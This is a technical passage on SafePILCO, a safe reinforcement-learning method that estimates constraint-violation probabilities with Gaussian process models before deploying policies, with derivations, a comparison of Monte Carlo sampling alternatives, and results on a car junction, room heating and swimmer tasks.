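If the only constraint is an upper limit $b$ on one coordinate, the probability of satisfying it is $\Phi((b - \mu)/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With limits on several uncorrelated coordinates, the integral over the resulting box is a product of such one-dimensional terms. If the coordinates are correlated, the integral no longer factors this way, but standard numerical routines can still compute the Gaussian probability of a box very accurately. Polymenakos therefore requires boxes aligned with the axes. A curved region would need its own integration method, and the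 program has to evaluate the integral at every step of every policy it tries.

When the *unsafe* set is the box, the program computes the probability of the box and subtracts it from 1 to get $q(x_t)$. In the junction problem, a collision means that both cars are within 10 metres of the junction. Suppose the model predicts that at some step the first car is 20 metres past the junction and the second is at it. The two positions are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The first car is within 10 metres with probability 0.023 and the second with probability 0.954, so the probability of a collision is about 0.022 and $q(x_t)$ is 0.978. The calculation does not need the velocities, because the positions alone also have a Gaussian distribution, and the program takes its mean and covariance from $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$.

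Finally, the program multiplies:

$$Q(\theta) \approx q(x_1) \times q(x_2) \times \dots \times q(x_T).$$

Polymenakos and colleagues derive this from the factorisation $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_T \mid x_{T-1})$, in which each state depends on the one before. They then replace every factor $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$ with the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(x_t \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)$, which depends on the predicted *distribution* of the previous state but not on its actual value. A car that was 1 metre from the forbidden box gets the same distribution for its next state as one that was 30 metres away. The replacement amounts to assuming that the steps are independent.

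### The gradient

The boundary of the safe set is sharp, since a state is either in S or not. But $q(x_t)$ changes smoothly when the predicted Gaussian moves or widens, and the Gaussian changes smoothly with the policy parameters $\theta$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{dq(x_t)}{d\theta} \prod_{j \ne t} q(x_j),$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dq(x_t)}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial q(x_t)}{\partial \mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial q(x_t)}{\partial \Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}.$$

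The derivatives of $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ depend on those of $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\Sigma_{t-1}$, so the program computes them step by step from the starting state. PILCO already does this for the expected cost. SafePILCO reuses these derivatives and adds only those of $q$ with respect to the mean and covariance.

A policy can have dozens or hundreds of parameters, and the gradient shows how to adjust all of them at once with one calculation. Without the gradient, the search would have to change parameters one at a time, or at random, and recompute the whole prediction after each change. Small reductions in risk, such as from 30% to 29%, also count as improvements.

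The two terms of the chain rule correspond to two ways of reducing the estimated risk. The policy can steer farther from the limit, or it can make the state more predictable, for instance with tighter feedback or by keeping to states where there are plenty of data. For a coordinate with a limit of 1, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, lowering the mean by 0.01 raises $q$ by about 0.002, and lowering the standard deviation by 0.01 raises it by about 0.004. PILCO's cost can favour uncertain regions, as described earlier, but the safety term usually favours more predictable ones.

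The product rule gives the search almost no guidance where the policy is least safe, because each step's gradient is multiplied by the probabilities that all the other steps are safe. If a policy has a 1% chance of being safe at each of three steps, the gradient for any one of them shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Taking the logarithm of $Q$ turns the product into a sum and removes this factor. Polymenakos and colleagues tried the logarithm as an alternative objective, along with a plain sum of the $q(x_t)$.

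### What goes wrong when the steps are multiplied

Suppose an episode has ten steps and an upper limit of 1, and the predicted state has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 at every step. The limit is then two standard deviations above the mean, so $q(x_t) = 0.977$ at each step. The probability that all ten steps are safe depends on how the steps are related, which the means and standard deviations don't determine.

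| How the ten steps are related | Probability that all are safe |
|---|---|
| Worst case (union bound) | 0.772 |
| Independent (the product) | 0.794 |
| Correlation 0.5 between every two steps | 0.867 |
| Correlation 0.9 between every two steps | 0.941 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.977 |

The two middle rows assume that the ten states are jointly Gaussian. With ε = 0.1, a policy needs a probability of at least 0.9 to pass. This policy fails the product test at every correlation, although it is safe enough if the correlation is 0.9 or higher. High correlation is common in physical systems. For example, a car that is too close to the junction now will usually still be too close half a second later, so the product counts what is effectively one violation several times.

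Long episodes make this worse. The junction problem has 50 steps, so with ε = 0.1 the average risk per step can be only about 0.2%. If violations typically last ten steps, the true risk per episode is closer to 1% than to 10%.

The product errs on the unsafe side, giving too low a probability of violation, when violations at different steps tend to happen in different episodes. Policies A and B from the comparison of constraints show errors in both directions. Policy B has brief violations at random times, with a risk of 0.5% at each of 100 steps. The product gives a violation probability of 39%, but the true figure is 50%. Policy A has rare violations that last 50 steps, and its true figure is 1%. If these are always the same 50 steps, the product is again 39%. It doesn't distinguish the two policies because it uses only the risk at each step.

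How bad can the unsafe error get? For a policy that passes the check, very little. The union bound limits the true risk to the sum of the risks at the individual steps, and $1 - q$ is never larger than $-\ln q$. If the product is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, it follows that

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - q(x_t)\bigr) \le -\ln \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t) \le -\ln(1 - \varepsilon).$$

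For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.105. So if every $q(x_t)$ is correct, a policy that passes at 10% has a true risk of at most 10.5%, whatever the dependence between steps. Assuming independence in the product can make the test reject many good policies, but it can hardly make it accept a bad one. The serious danger is that the $q(x_t)$ are wrong.

### Finer time steps

The designer partly chooses the length of a time step. Shorter steps miss fewer collisions that happen between one state and the next, but they make the multiplication less accurate. If the ten steps in the example become 100 over the same period, with the same mean and standard deviation, the product falls from 0.794 to 0.10, even though the motion is no more dangerous.

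Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, studied robots that follow a planned path under Gaussian noise. They showed that two common estimates of the collision probability become uselessly high as the path is checked at more points. The additive estimate applies the union bound to points along the path, and the multiplicative estimate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities of being safe at each point. On a fixed path, the risk at every point is at least some positive number $p_{\min}$. With $k$ points, the additive estimate is at least $k\,p_{\min}$, which goes to infinity as $k$ grows, and the multiplicative estimate is at least $1 - (1 - p_{\min})^k$, which goes to 1. With fine enough steps, both estimates exceed any risk limit below 1, so every path is rejected.

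Both estimates were already much too high at ordinary step sizes. In one set of planar problems, the true collision probability averaged 1.01%, while the additive estimate averaged 22.67% and the multiplicative one 20.35%. For a robot moving in three dimensions, with about 70 points per path, the true probability averaged 0.66%, the additive estimate 12.26% and the multiplicative one 11.68%.

A refinement instead multiplies the *conditional* probabilities of being safe at each step $t$ given that all earlier steps were safe. Exact conditional probabilities would give the exact answer, but in practice the methods fit a new Gaussian at each step to the trajectories that are still safe, and the fits are imperfect. In the planar problems this estimate averaged 2.04%, about twice the true value. In three dimensions it averaged 0.59%, slightly below the true value, so it can err in either direction.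 *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues, 2016) also reports that the estimate tended to overstate the risk more as the steps became finer.

Overstating the risk may do less harm than one would expect from these numbers. Janson and colleagues point out that the tails of a Gaussian fall off so fast that a small extra distance from the obstacle greatly reduces the risk. In the ten-step example, lowering the mean from 0.50 to about 0.42 raises the product to 0.9. The harm becomes serious when there is no room to move, for example when the extra margin closes the only gap between two obstacles and the planner finds no acceptable path.

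They also think these estimates may rank paths well even when the absolute values are far off. This is a good argument for using the product to search for a safer policy, because that only requires knowing which way is safer. It is a much weaker argument for comparing the product with a fixed tolerance.

### Counting simulated trajectories

*Monte Carlo sampling* needs no assumption about how the time steps are related. The program simulates $m$ complete trajectories in the model and computes the fraction $\hat{p}$ that leave the safe set at any point. Each of these trajectories counts once, even if it spends 50 steps outside the set. The program can also check for collisions that occur between time steps. The safe set can have any shape, because the program only tests whether a given point lies inside it.

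The estimate $\hat{p}$ from $m$ simulated trajectories has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, where $p$ is the true probability. With $p$ = 0.1 and 1,000 trajectories, this is about one percentage point, which is good enough for most purposes at SafePILCO's usual tolerance. Rare events require more trajectories. Estimating a risk of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000. Simulating them puts no wear on the machine, but the program may have to repeat the simulations for every candidate policy.

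*Importance sampling* makes the rare event more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for this change. The program draws the noise from an altered distribution $P'$, for instance one that pushes the robot towards the nearest obstacle. It weights each trajectory by $P/P'$, the trajectory's probability density under the real noise distribution $P$ divided by its density under $P'$. The weighted fraction of collisions is still correct on average. But someone has to choose $P'$, and a bad choice makes the estimate less reliable. If $P'$ rarely produces a kind of collision that is fairly likely under $P$, a single such trajectory can have a very large weight and distort the whole estimate.

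Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, tested importance sampling on a simulated aeroplane with eight state variables and a collision risk of about 0.4%. With 1,000 trajectories, plain Monte Carlo had a standard error of 0.209 percentage points, about half the risk being estimated. Importance sampling reduced the error to 0.048, and a version that adjusts the sampling distribution as results come in reduced it to 0.043. Plain Monte Carlo would need over 20 times as many trajectories to match that precision. The adaptive version gave a usable estimate for a 13-second flight within 500 trajectories, which took about two seconds.

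Janson and colleagues also use the additive estimate to reduce the variance of the simulated collision estimate. They count how many simplified obstacle boundaries each simulated trajectory crosses. The expected value of this count is easy to compute exactly, so they can measure how far the simulated average differs from it by chance and subtract a corresponding amount from the collision estimate. The count, known as a *control variate*, had a correlation of around 0.8 with actual collisions, which alone removes about 64% of the variance.

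Both techniques require knowing where collisions are likely. All Monte Carlo methods are also difficult to use for policy search because the count changes in jumps. A tiny change to the policy usually leaves every simulated trajectory on the same side of the boundary, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Some methods, such as the formula by Chen and colleagues, can still estimate a gradient, but the estimate is noisy, whereas SafePILCO's gradient is exact for its approximate model.

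Ichter and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a rough estimate for the search and an accurate one for the final test. Their planner for a simulated quadrotor compares over 100,000 partial paths using only 128 simulated trajectories for each risk estimate and a simplified description of the obstacles. It then runs a full Monte Carlo test on the best complete paths. The whole procedure takes about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. SafePILCO could likewise use the differentiable product to guide the search and simulated trajectories to decide whether the policy may run.

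### Sampling whole functions from a Gaussian process

In these motion-planning studies, the dynamics are known and only the noise is random. In SafePILCO, the dynamics function $f$ is also uncertain, so a simulation has to draw $f$ as well as the noise. The obvious method is to draw the next state from the model's predicted Gaussian, feed it back into the model, and repeat. *HopCast* (2025) describes this procedure for learned models that, like a Gaussian process, predict a mean and a variance. With a Gaussian process, it amounts to drawing a new $f$ at every step, although the real system has only one.

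For example, a system might drift by the same unknown amount $b$ at every step of a ten-step episode, with a policy that does not correct the drift. The model gives $b$ a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the limit is 1. If the program draws $b$ once per episode, the final position is $10b$, which has a standard deviation of 1, and the system crosses the limit with probability 16%. If the program redraws $b$ at each step, the errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the final position is only 0.32, and the estimated risk is about 0.1%.

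PILCO's treatment of errors in $f$ as fresh noise, mentioned earlier, has the same effect, because the covariance update has no term for errors that persist. In this example, the product of the $q(x_t)$ gives a risk of about 0.15%, so the policy would easily pass with ε = 0.1, even though the model's uncertainty implies a risk of 16%. The limit of 10.5% does not apply here because the $q(x_t)$ are wrong. SafePILCO therefore assumes independence between the steps twice, once in the prediction and once in the multiplication. The multiplication usually overstates the risk, while the prediction can understate it by a factor of a hundred, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

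The remedy is to draw one function for each trajectory and keep it until the end. *ViBR-WM* (2026) does this with a Bayesian regression model. Each simulated trajectory uses a single draw of the model's parameters for all its steps, and only the noise is new at each step. A Gaussian process has no finite list of parameters to draw, so it needs another route. Zwane, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, in *Safe Trajectory Sampling in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a result called Matheron's rule:

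$$f_{\text{post}}(\tilde{x}) = f_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{x}) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\bigl(y - f_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{X}) - e\bigr).$$

The program draws a random function $f_{\text{prior}}$ without using the data and evaluates it at the training inputs $\tilde{X}$. It then adds a correction, which includes a random draw $e$ of the observation noise, to pull the function towards the observations $y$. The result is one complete function that the program can evaluate wherever the trajectory goes, with computation that grows only linearly with the number of evaluations.

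The initial random function is usually an approximation, such as a sum of cosines with random frequencies. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a survey, compares the computation time of this approximation with that of an exact Gaussian process. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to $N$ observations takes time proportional to $N^3$, and each prediction takes time proportional to $N^2$. With $p$ cosine features, these times are proportional to $Np^2$ and $p^2$, which is much faster when $p$ is small compared with $N$.

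Zwane and colleagues use the sampled trajectories to train a policy for a robot arm that has to reach a target beneath an overhead obstacle. They discard the trajectories that violate the constraint, estimate the expected return from the rest, and follow its gradient. They trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on a physical arm without further adjustment. But an average over only the safe trajectories does not show how many were unsafe. If only 60% of a policy's trajectories are safe but their return is high, the policy could score better than one that is nearly always safe. The discarded fraction is more useful for a pre-deployment check because it is a Monte Carlo estimate of the probability of a violation.

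That fraction is meaningful only if the Gaussian process describes the uncertainty about the real system correctly. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, make a different assumption. They do not require the real function to be a typical draw from the model, only that its roughness, by a measure tied to the kernel, stays below a known limit. Instead of counting failures, they ask how many functions the program must draw before at least one is within a distance $r$ of the real one everywhere. A control plan that is safe for every sampled function, with a margin for $r$ and the noise, is then safe for the real system too. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

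$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\bigl(1 - e^{-(C + \phi(r))}\bigr)}$$

functions. The number $C$ depends on the data and on the roughness limit, and $\phi(r)$ grows as the required distance shrinks.

The number of sampled functions required grows exponentially with $C + \phi(r)$. For δ = 0.01, it is about 800 if $C + \phi(r)$ is 5, about 117,000 if it is 10, and about 2.6 billion if it is 20. The known upper bound on $\phi(r)$ for the squared exponential kernel also grows quickly with the number of state and action variables. A few thousand sampled functions are enough to estimate a 10% risk under the model's assumptions, but may be far too few to guarantee that any of them resembles the real system.

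## The check before deployment and how it performed

SafePILCO uses its estimate of $Q(\theta)$ twice, first to guide the search for a policy and then to decide whether that policy may run on the real system.

The search maximises

$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) + \xi\, Q(\theta),$$

where $R$ is the expected total reward that the model predicts for an episode and $\xi$ is a positive weight. In most of the studies, the reward at each step is a bell-shaped function of the distance to a target state. It equals 1 at the target and falls towards 0 away from it, so $R$ lies between 0 and the number of steps T. $Q$ is a probability and lies between 0 and 1. The weight $\xi$ is therefore the amount of reward that the search would give up to go from certain violation to certain safety.

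### The algorithm

Polymenakos gives the procedure as pseudocode, which amounts to the following.

1. Choose random policy parameters $\theta$ and a starting value for $\xi$.
2. Run random actions on the real system and record what happens. No model exists yet, so nothing checks these first episodes.
3. Fit the Gaussian processes to the data.
4. Search inside the model for the $\theta$ that maximises $J$, following the gradient until the search converges or reaches a time limit.
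5. Compute $Q$ for the resulting candidate policy.
6. If $Q$ is not above $1 - \varepsilon$, reject the policy, multiply $\xi$ by 1.5 and return to step 4 with the same model.
7. If $Q$ is above $1 - \varepsilon$, run the policy on the real system for one episode, add the new data, refit the model and return to step 4. If $Q$ is also above a second, stricter limit, multiply $\xi$ by 0.75 first.

The loop ends when the policy performs the task or the budget of time or episodes runs out.

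The term $\xi Q$ steers the search, but only the comparison of $Q$ with $1 - \varepsilon$ can stop a policy from being deployed. The comparison is necessary because, as with PILCO's penalties, a high enough reward can outweigh the risk, so the policy with the highest $J$ may be unsafe.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 10% and the search can reach two policies. A fast one has $R = 30$ and $Q = 0.50$, and a cautious one has $R = 20$ and $Q = 0.95$. With $\xi = 10$, the fast policy scores 35 and the cautious one 29.5, so the search proposes the fast policy, which is predicted to fail in half of all episodes. The check rejects it and $\xi$ rises to 15, but the fast policy still scores higher, 37.5 to 34.25. After a second rejection, $\xi$ rises to 22.5 and the cautious policy scores higher, 41.4 to 41.3, then passes the check and runs.

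Lowering $\xi$ after a very safe policy corrects for a weight that is too high, which makes policies safer than the designer asked for and slower than they need to be. Polymenakos found it useful to start with a high weight. The first policies are then safe enough to pass the check, and running them provides data that improves the model. Policies perform better as the model improves and $\xi$ comes down.

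A known weakness of a weighted sum is that it can miss the best policy that meets the safety limit. In the example, a third policy with $R = 20.5$ and $Q = 0.91$ would meet the 10% tolerance and earn more than the cautious policy, so it would be the best answer to the original problem. But no value of $\xi$ would select it, because the fast policy scores higher when $\xi$ is small and the cautious one scores higher when $\xi$ is large. Polymenakos considered more careful ways of combining the two goals, such as letting the optimiser adjust $\xi$ as it goes, but expected them to gain little because the search finds only a local optimum and a model learned from so little data is inaccurate.

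### When no policy passes

A rejection produces no new data, so the model stays the same and only $\xi$ changes before the next search. Changing $\xi$ is enough if the search was too greedy, but it doesn't help if the model is too uncertain for any policy to pass the check.

Polymenakos shows both cases with two runs of the junction problem. In one, the check rejected the first five candidates and later ones passed. In the other, it rejected candidates for 20 rounds, and no policy ran. Twenty increases multiply $\xi$ by about 3,300, so by the end the reward hardly counted in the objective, and increasing $\xi$ further would probably not have helped. The search may also have been stuck where $Q$ and its gradient are nearly zero.

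Polymenakos calls this a legitimate outcome. It may mean that no available policy is safe, but more often the model has too little data, and its predictions are so uncertain that safe policies look dangerous. A machine that stands still is safer than one that crashes, but the engineer is left in a deadlock, because the program can't collect the data it needs to approve a policy until it has approved one. In *SafePILCO*, Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) advise collecting more data before the first search when a small data set makes the model's fitted parameters unstable. That could also break the deadlock, but if the extra data come from random actions, nobody has checked those episodes for safety.

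The check and the search also use the same estimate of $Q$, so the check is less independent than it looks. A search that increases this estimate tends to find policies that are safe, but also policies that only look safe because the model is wrong about them. The check cannot distinguish between them because it repeats the calculation that the search optimised.

### The fixed penalty

The obvious rival is a penalty for bad states with a weight that the designer chooses once. Deisenroth and colleagues used one for the robot arm that stacked foam blocks. Their cost was

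$$c(x) = -\sum_k c_k^+(x) + \sum_j \iota_j\, c_j^-(x),$$

where each $c_k^+$ is a bell-shaped bonus around a desirable state, each $c_j^-$ a bell-shaped penalty around an obstacle, and $\iota_j$ the weight of that penalty. They placed one penalty on each block already in the tower and set every weight to 1. Where a bonus and a penalty overlap, the best state shifts a little, so the arm aimed slightly above the target instead of exactly at it.

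They trained a separate controller for each of five blocks, with four random starts and ten training episodes per start, for 200 episodes in all. The arm hit the tower in 75 of these episodes without penalties and in 7 (3.5%) with them. In tests after training, the arm placed the block successfully in about 89% of attempts with penalties and 42% without, largely because a controller that clips the top of the tower also fails at stacking. The only drawback was that learning started to show progress one or two episodes later.

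Seven collisions are few, but the same researchers later wrote that the method learned without any. The later paper may refer to other runs. More important, these experiments took place on a real arm, and nothing blocked a bad policy. Anyone arguing for a check has to start from the fact that a fixed penalty already worked quite well on hardware.

For comparison, Polymenakos and colleagues built a version of PILCO that uses penalties of this kind with a fixed weight $\xi$ and runs every policy the search produces.

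### Two cars at a junction

The first study used the junction problem, with ε = 0.10. Each episode lasted 25 seconds, divided into 50 steps. Both cars started 50 to 70 metres from the junction at about 10 metres per second, in six different combinations. The program could apply up to 2,000 newtons to the first, 1,000-kilogram car, changing its speed by up to about 2 metres per second every second. If both cars start 50 metres away and neither changes speed, they meet at the junction after five seconds. Full braking would stop the first car after about 25 metres, so a safe policy exists, but it is difficult to find a good one from a single episode of random driving.

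Each method had 48 runs, with at most 15 deployments per run. The cost measures only how well the first car crossed the junction, and lower is better.

| Method | Collisions | Deployments | Collisions per deployment | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePILCO | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 1 | 614 | 720 | 85.3% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 20 | 81 | 720 | 11.3% | 9.96 |

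SafePILCO stayed within its 10% tolerance. With a fixed penalty of weight 1, the car drove straight through and collided most of the time. A fixed penalty can also work if its weight is well chosen. With a weight of 10, it was slightly safer per deployment than SafePILCO, but its cost was about 11% higher.

The penalty weight is hard to choose. Doubling it from 10 to 20 should have made the policies safer, but collisions rose from 32 to 81 and the cost did not improve. Polymenakos notes only that the baseline is sensitive to the weight. The stronger penalty may have left the search in worse local optima, though that is a guess. An engineer could not have known in advance that 10 was the right value, and the runs with the other two weights produced 695 collisions. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine, tuning the weight would cause the damage that the penalty was supposed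 to prevent.

SafePILCO had fewer deployments because the check rejected some policies. In one of the 48 runs, no policy passed, so the car never moved under a learned policy. The 30 collisions average about 0.6 per run, which illustrates how a tolerance of 10% per episode adds up over many episodes.

### What the search should maximise

Since the check protects the system, the search can use any safety term that leads to policies that pass, not only $Q$. Polymenakos and colleagues compared four such terms on the junction problem, in 32 runs each, again with at most 15 deployments per run. The check used $Q$ in every case.

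| Safety term in the objective | Collisions | Deployments | Collisions per deployment | Average cost | Runs where no policy passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$, the product of the $q(x_t)$ | 12 | 327 | 3.7% | 8.75 | 0 |
| Exponential penalty | 8 | 412 | 1.9% | 9.19 | 0 |
| Logarithm of $Q$ | 4 | 166 | 2.4% | 8.78 | 4 |
| Sum of the $q(x_t)$ | 11 | 315 | 3.5% | 9.28 | 6 |

All four stayed well below 10%, which suggests that the check is the main limit on collisions and that the choice of term mainly affects how often the search succeeds.

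The logarithm did surprisingly badly by that measure. It left 4 of 32 runs without an acceptable policy and led to about half as many deployments as the product, although it avoids the vanishing gradient and so should have helped most with very unsafe policies. Maximising the sum of the $q(x_t)$ failed in 6 runs. This is the same as minimising the expected number of unsafe steps, the quantity used in expected-cost constraints. Polymenakos and colleagues concluded that the logarithm and the sum both made the optimisation harder. They kept the product because it performed well and was simple, since the search and the check then use the same quantity.

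There is also a good case for the exponential penalty. It gave the most deployments, the lowest collision rate and no failed runs, with a cost 5% above that of the product. One would also expect a low collision rate if a search that doesn't optimise $Q$ gives the check a fairer test. But the difference is between 8 collisions and 12, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The average costs may also be misleading, because they exclude runs in which no policy passed. If those runs were the hard ones, the logarithm and the sum look better in the table than they were.

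### How to set the weight

A second comparison kept the exponential penalty throughout and changed only how the program set the weight $\xi$. One version kept $\xi$ fixed and had no check. Another had the check and raised $\xi$ after each rejection, but never lowered it. The full method also lowered $\xi$ after very safe policies.

| Method | Starting ξ | Collisions | Deployments | Average cost |
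|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, no check | 5 | 36 | 240 | 7.54 |
| Fixed weight, no check | 10 | 0 | 240 | 13.31 |
| Check, ξ only rises | 5 | 0 | 138 | 14.45 |
| Check, ξ rises and falls | 5 | 1 | 97 | 14.51 |
| Check, ξ rises and falls | 10 | 2 | 138 | 12.66 |

The check made the collision rate depend less on the starting weight. Lowering the weight from 10 to 5 raised the rate from zero to 15% without the check, but both weights gave a rate of about 1% with it.

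The evidence for lowering $\xi$ is much weaker. Starting from 5, the version that could lower it had one more collision and fewer deployments than the version that couldn't, and nearly the same cost. Starting from 10, the full method had a cost about 5% lower than the fixed weight of 10, but it had two collisions and the fixed weight had none. Polymenakos describes the full method's results as similar or better and more robust to the initial choice. The robustness claim is well supported, but the table's evidence that the results are similar or better is mixed.

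With a fixed weight of 10, the first experiment had 32 collisions in 720 deployments, while the second had none in 240 but a much higher cost. If each deployment in the second experiment had carried the same 4.4% risk, the chance of no collisions would have been about 1 in 50,000. The settings must have differed in some way that the thesis does not describe, so results can be compared within each table but not between tables.

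### Heating two rooms

The conference paper contains only the junction problem. Polymenakos and colleagues added two more studies in an extended version, and the thesis also includes them.

One is the heating problem with the 20.5 °C limit, in which a single air supply heats two adjacent rooms. Room 1 starts at 15 °C and should reach 20 °C. Room 2, where the limit applies, is already at 20 °C and overheats if the program heats Room 1 aggressively. The state has seven coordinates, including wall temperatures, and the program controls only the temperature of the supplied air. The simulator's parameters came from measurements in a building of Oxford's computer science department.

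Each method had ten runs. Each run began with 72 hours of data, followed by five 12-hour episodes with a learned policy. The tolerance was 5%. The error is how far the two rooms typically were from their target temperature.

| Method | Episodes with a violation, out of 5 | Unsafe steps per run | Temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PILCO | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 26.1 ± 8.7 | 0.94 ± 0.32 |
| SafePILCO | 0 | 0 | 0.95 ± 0.31 |
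| Fixed penalty, ξ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 ± 0.41 |

Plain PILCO ignores the limit when it searches for a policy. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent only with nine runs breaking the limit in every episode and the tenth never breaking it. SafePILCO never broke the limit, and it kept the rooms on average almost as close to their targets as plain PILCO did. This is the best result of the three studies, and it shows that a policy could respect the limit and still heat the rooms well.

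The fixed penalty was just as safe, but its error was about 30% higher, even though Polymenakos and colleagues had tuned its shape and weight as well as they could. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only ten runs and the spread was so large.

The heating task suits the method unusually well because the simulated temperatures follow linear equations and the policy was also linear. A Gaussian stays Gaussian when it passes through a linear system, so moment matching is almost exact if the learned model is close to linear. The cars at the junction also follow linear equations, but their policy was not linear. Polymenakos notes that an engineer who knew either system's equations could have designed an optimal controller by standard methods. In the heating task, the program also had access to all seven temperatures, whereas the original benchmark provides only one.

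### The swimming robot

The swimmer is the only strongly nonlinear system of the three. It has eight state variables and two actions, one for each joint. It makes progress only if the joints move in coordination, so early episodes produce little useful reward. The constraint is the limit on joint angles that Polymenakos added to the task.

Each run started with ten episodes of random actions and then allowed at most ten deployments of 25 steps. The tolerance was 10%. The table shows the return of the best deployment in each run, averaged over ten runs.

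| Method | Episodes with a violation, out of 10 | Unsafe steps per run | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 1 | 7.4 ± 2.6 | 59.2 ± 28.8 | 10.63 ± 0.87 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 10 | 0.3 ± 0.64 | 1.3 ± 3.6 | 4.80 ± 2.09 |
| SafePILCO | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 4.07 | 7.63 ± 2.15 |

SafePILCO fell between the two fixed penalties on both safety and reward. The heavier penalty, with a weight of 10, was safer but earned 37% less reward than SafePILCO. The lighter one earned 39% more but bent a joint too far in most episodes. A designer who wanted as few violations as possible would choose the heavier penalty, while one who accepted a 10% risk of violation would choose SafePILCO for its higher reward.

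The observed rate equaled the 10% tolerance, which suggests that the model underestimated the risk for at least some policies. Every policy that ran had an estimated risk below 10%, and multiplying the step probabilities together usually overstates the risk. If the predictions for the individual steps had been right, the observed rate should have been below the tolerance, probably by a good margin. If the check also rejected some candidates and left fewer than ten deployments per run, the rate per deployment was above the tolerance.

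A hundred episodes, with about ten violations, are too few to show whether the true rate is within the tolerance. If the episodes were independent, that rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 18%. But the check kept violations below the tolerance on the two linear systems and only just at it on the nonlinear one, as one would expect from the approximations.

### Software and a second set of tests

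Polymenakos and colleagues built the public tool as a Python package with separate parts for the dynamics model, the policy, the reward and the simulated task. The original PILCO program was written in MATLAB with hand-coded gradients, so anyone who wanted a new type of policy or reward had to derive and program its derivatives. The Python version computes them automatically, which also makes it easier to add the safety term.

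The closest thing to a replication of the earlier results is the same group's tests of this package, which used ten runs per task and somewhat different settings. In a version of the junction problem with a tolerance of 5%, there were no violations, and the check blocked an average of 1.4 episodes per run. The heating problem, also at 5%, had no violations and no blocked episodes. In the swimmer, where the joints had to stay below 95 degrees and the tolerance was 20%, there were four violations, each in a different run. With up to 12 episodes per run, that is roughly one episode in thirty, well below the tolerance.

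These results are better than those from the first swimmer study, despite the looser tolerance, and they confirm that the method can learn a constrained task from a few episodes. Other settings also changed, so the results don't show that the estimate of $Q$ had become more accurate.

The package also leaves the user some decisions that directly affect the check. With little data, the automatic choice of the model's noise level and length-scales can produce extreme values. Polymenakos and colleagues recommend fixing the noise level by hand, as their own examples do, or restricting the other values with prior assumptions. If the user sets the noise level too low, the predictions become too narrow, which can make the computed $Q$ too high, and the program may then approve policies it should reject. Polymenakos and colleagues add that a mismatch between the computed risk and the actual violations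 can indicate a faulty model or a mistake in the constraint. This advice is sound, but the user learns of the mismatch only after the violations have occurred.

Two other restrictions narrow the range of suitable tasks. First, the search needs a formula for the reward that it can average over a Gaussian, so the user often has to train on a substitute for the real reward. In the junction problem, the natural reward subtracted a point for every step before the car had crossed, but the program used the car's position instead. Second, episodes have to start from similar states. If they can start almost anywhere, one Gaussian covers so much of the state space that its prediction barely narrows down where the system will go.

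### Later methods

None of the SafePILCO results comes from a physical system. Polymenakos leaves tests on real hardware to future work and expects noisy sensors and unpredictable disturbances to cause difficulties there. The experiments are also small by current standards, and later work has changed most parts of the method.

In *SAMBA*, Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) also built on PILCO. They constrained the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost in the worst fraction of outcomes, so a severe failure counts for more than a slight one. Their method also seeks out states where new data would improve the Gaussian process, which could ease the data shortage that causes SafePILCO to deadlock. They reported orders of magnitude fewer samples and violations than the methods they compared it with.

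Kamthe and Deisenroth's method, GP-MPC, plans during the episode. It uses the same moment matching to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the resulting state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists two advantages over PILCO: GP-MPC handles constraints more easily, and it updates the model after every step instead of after every episode. The second advantage matters a lot for safety because SafePILCO approves a policy once and then runs it for the whole episode, even if the first few steps show that the prediction was wrong.

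Later work also used adaptive penalties. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that its method broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes on a simulated running robot. In a racing game where the program received only images as input, the method reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In tests with fixed penalties, as with the swimmer, the program often broke the constraint when the penalty was low and often failed to learn the task at all when it was high.

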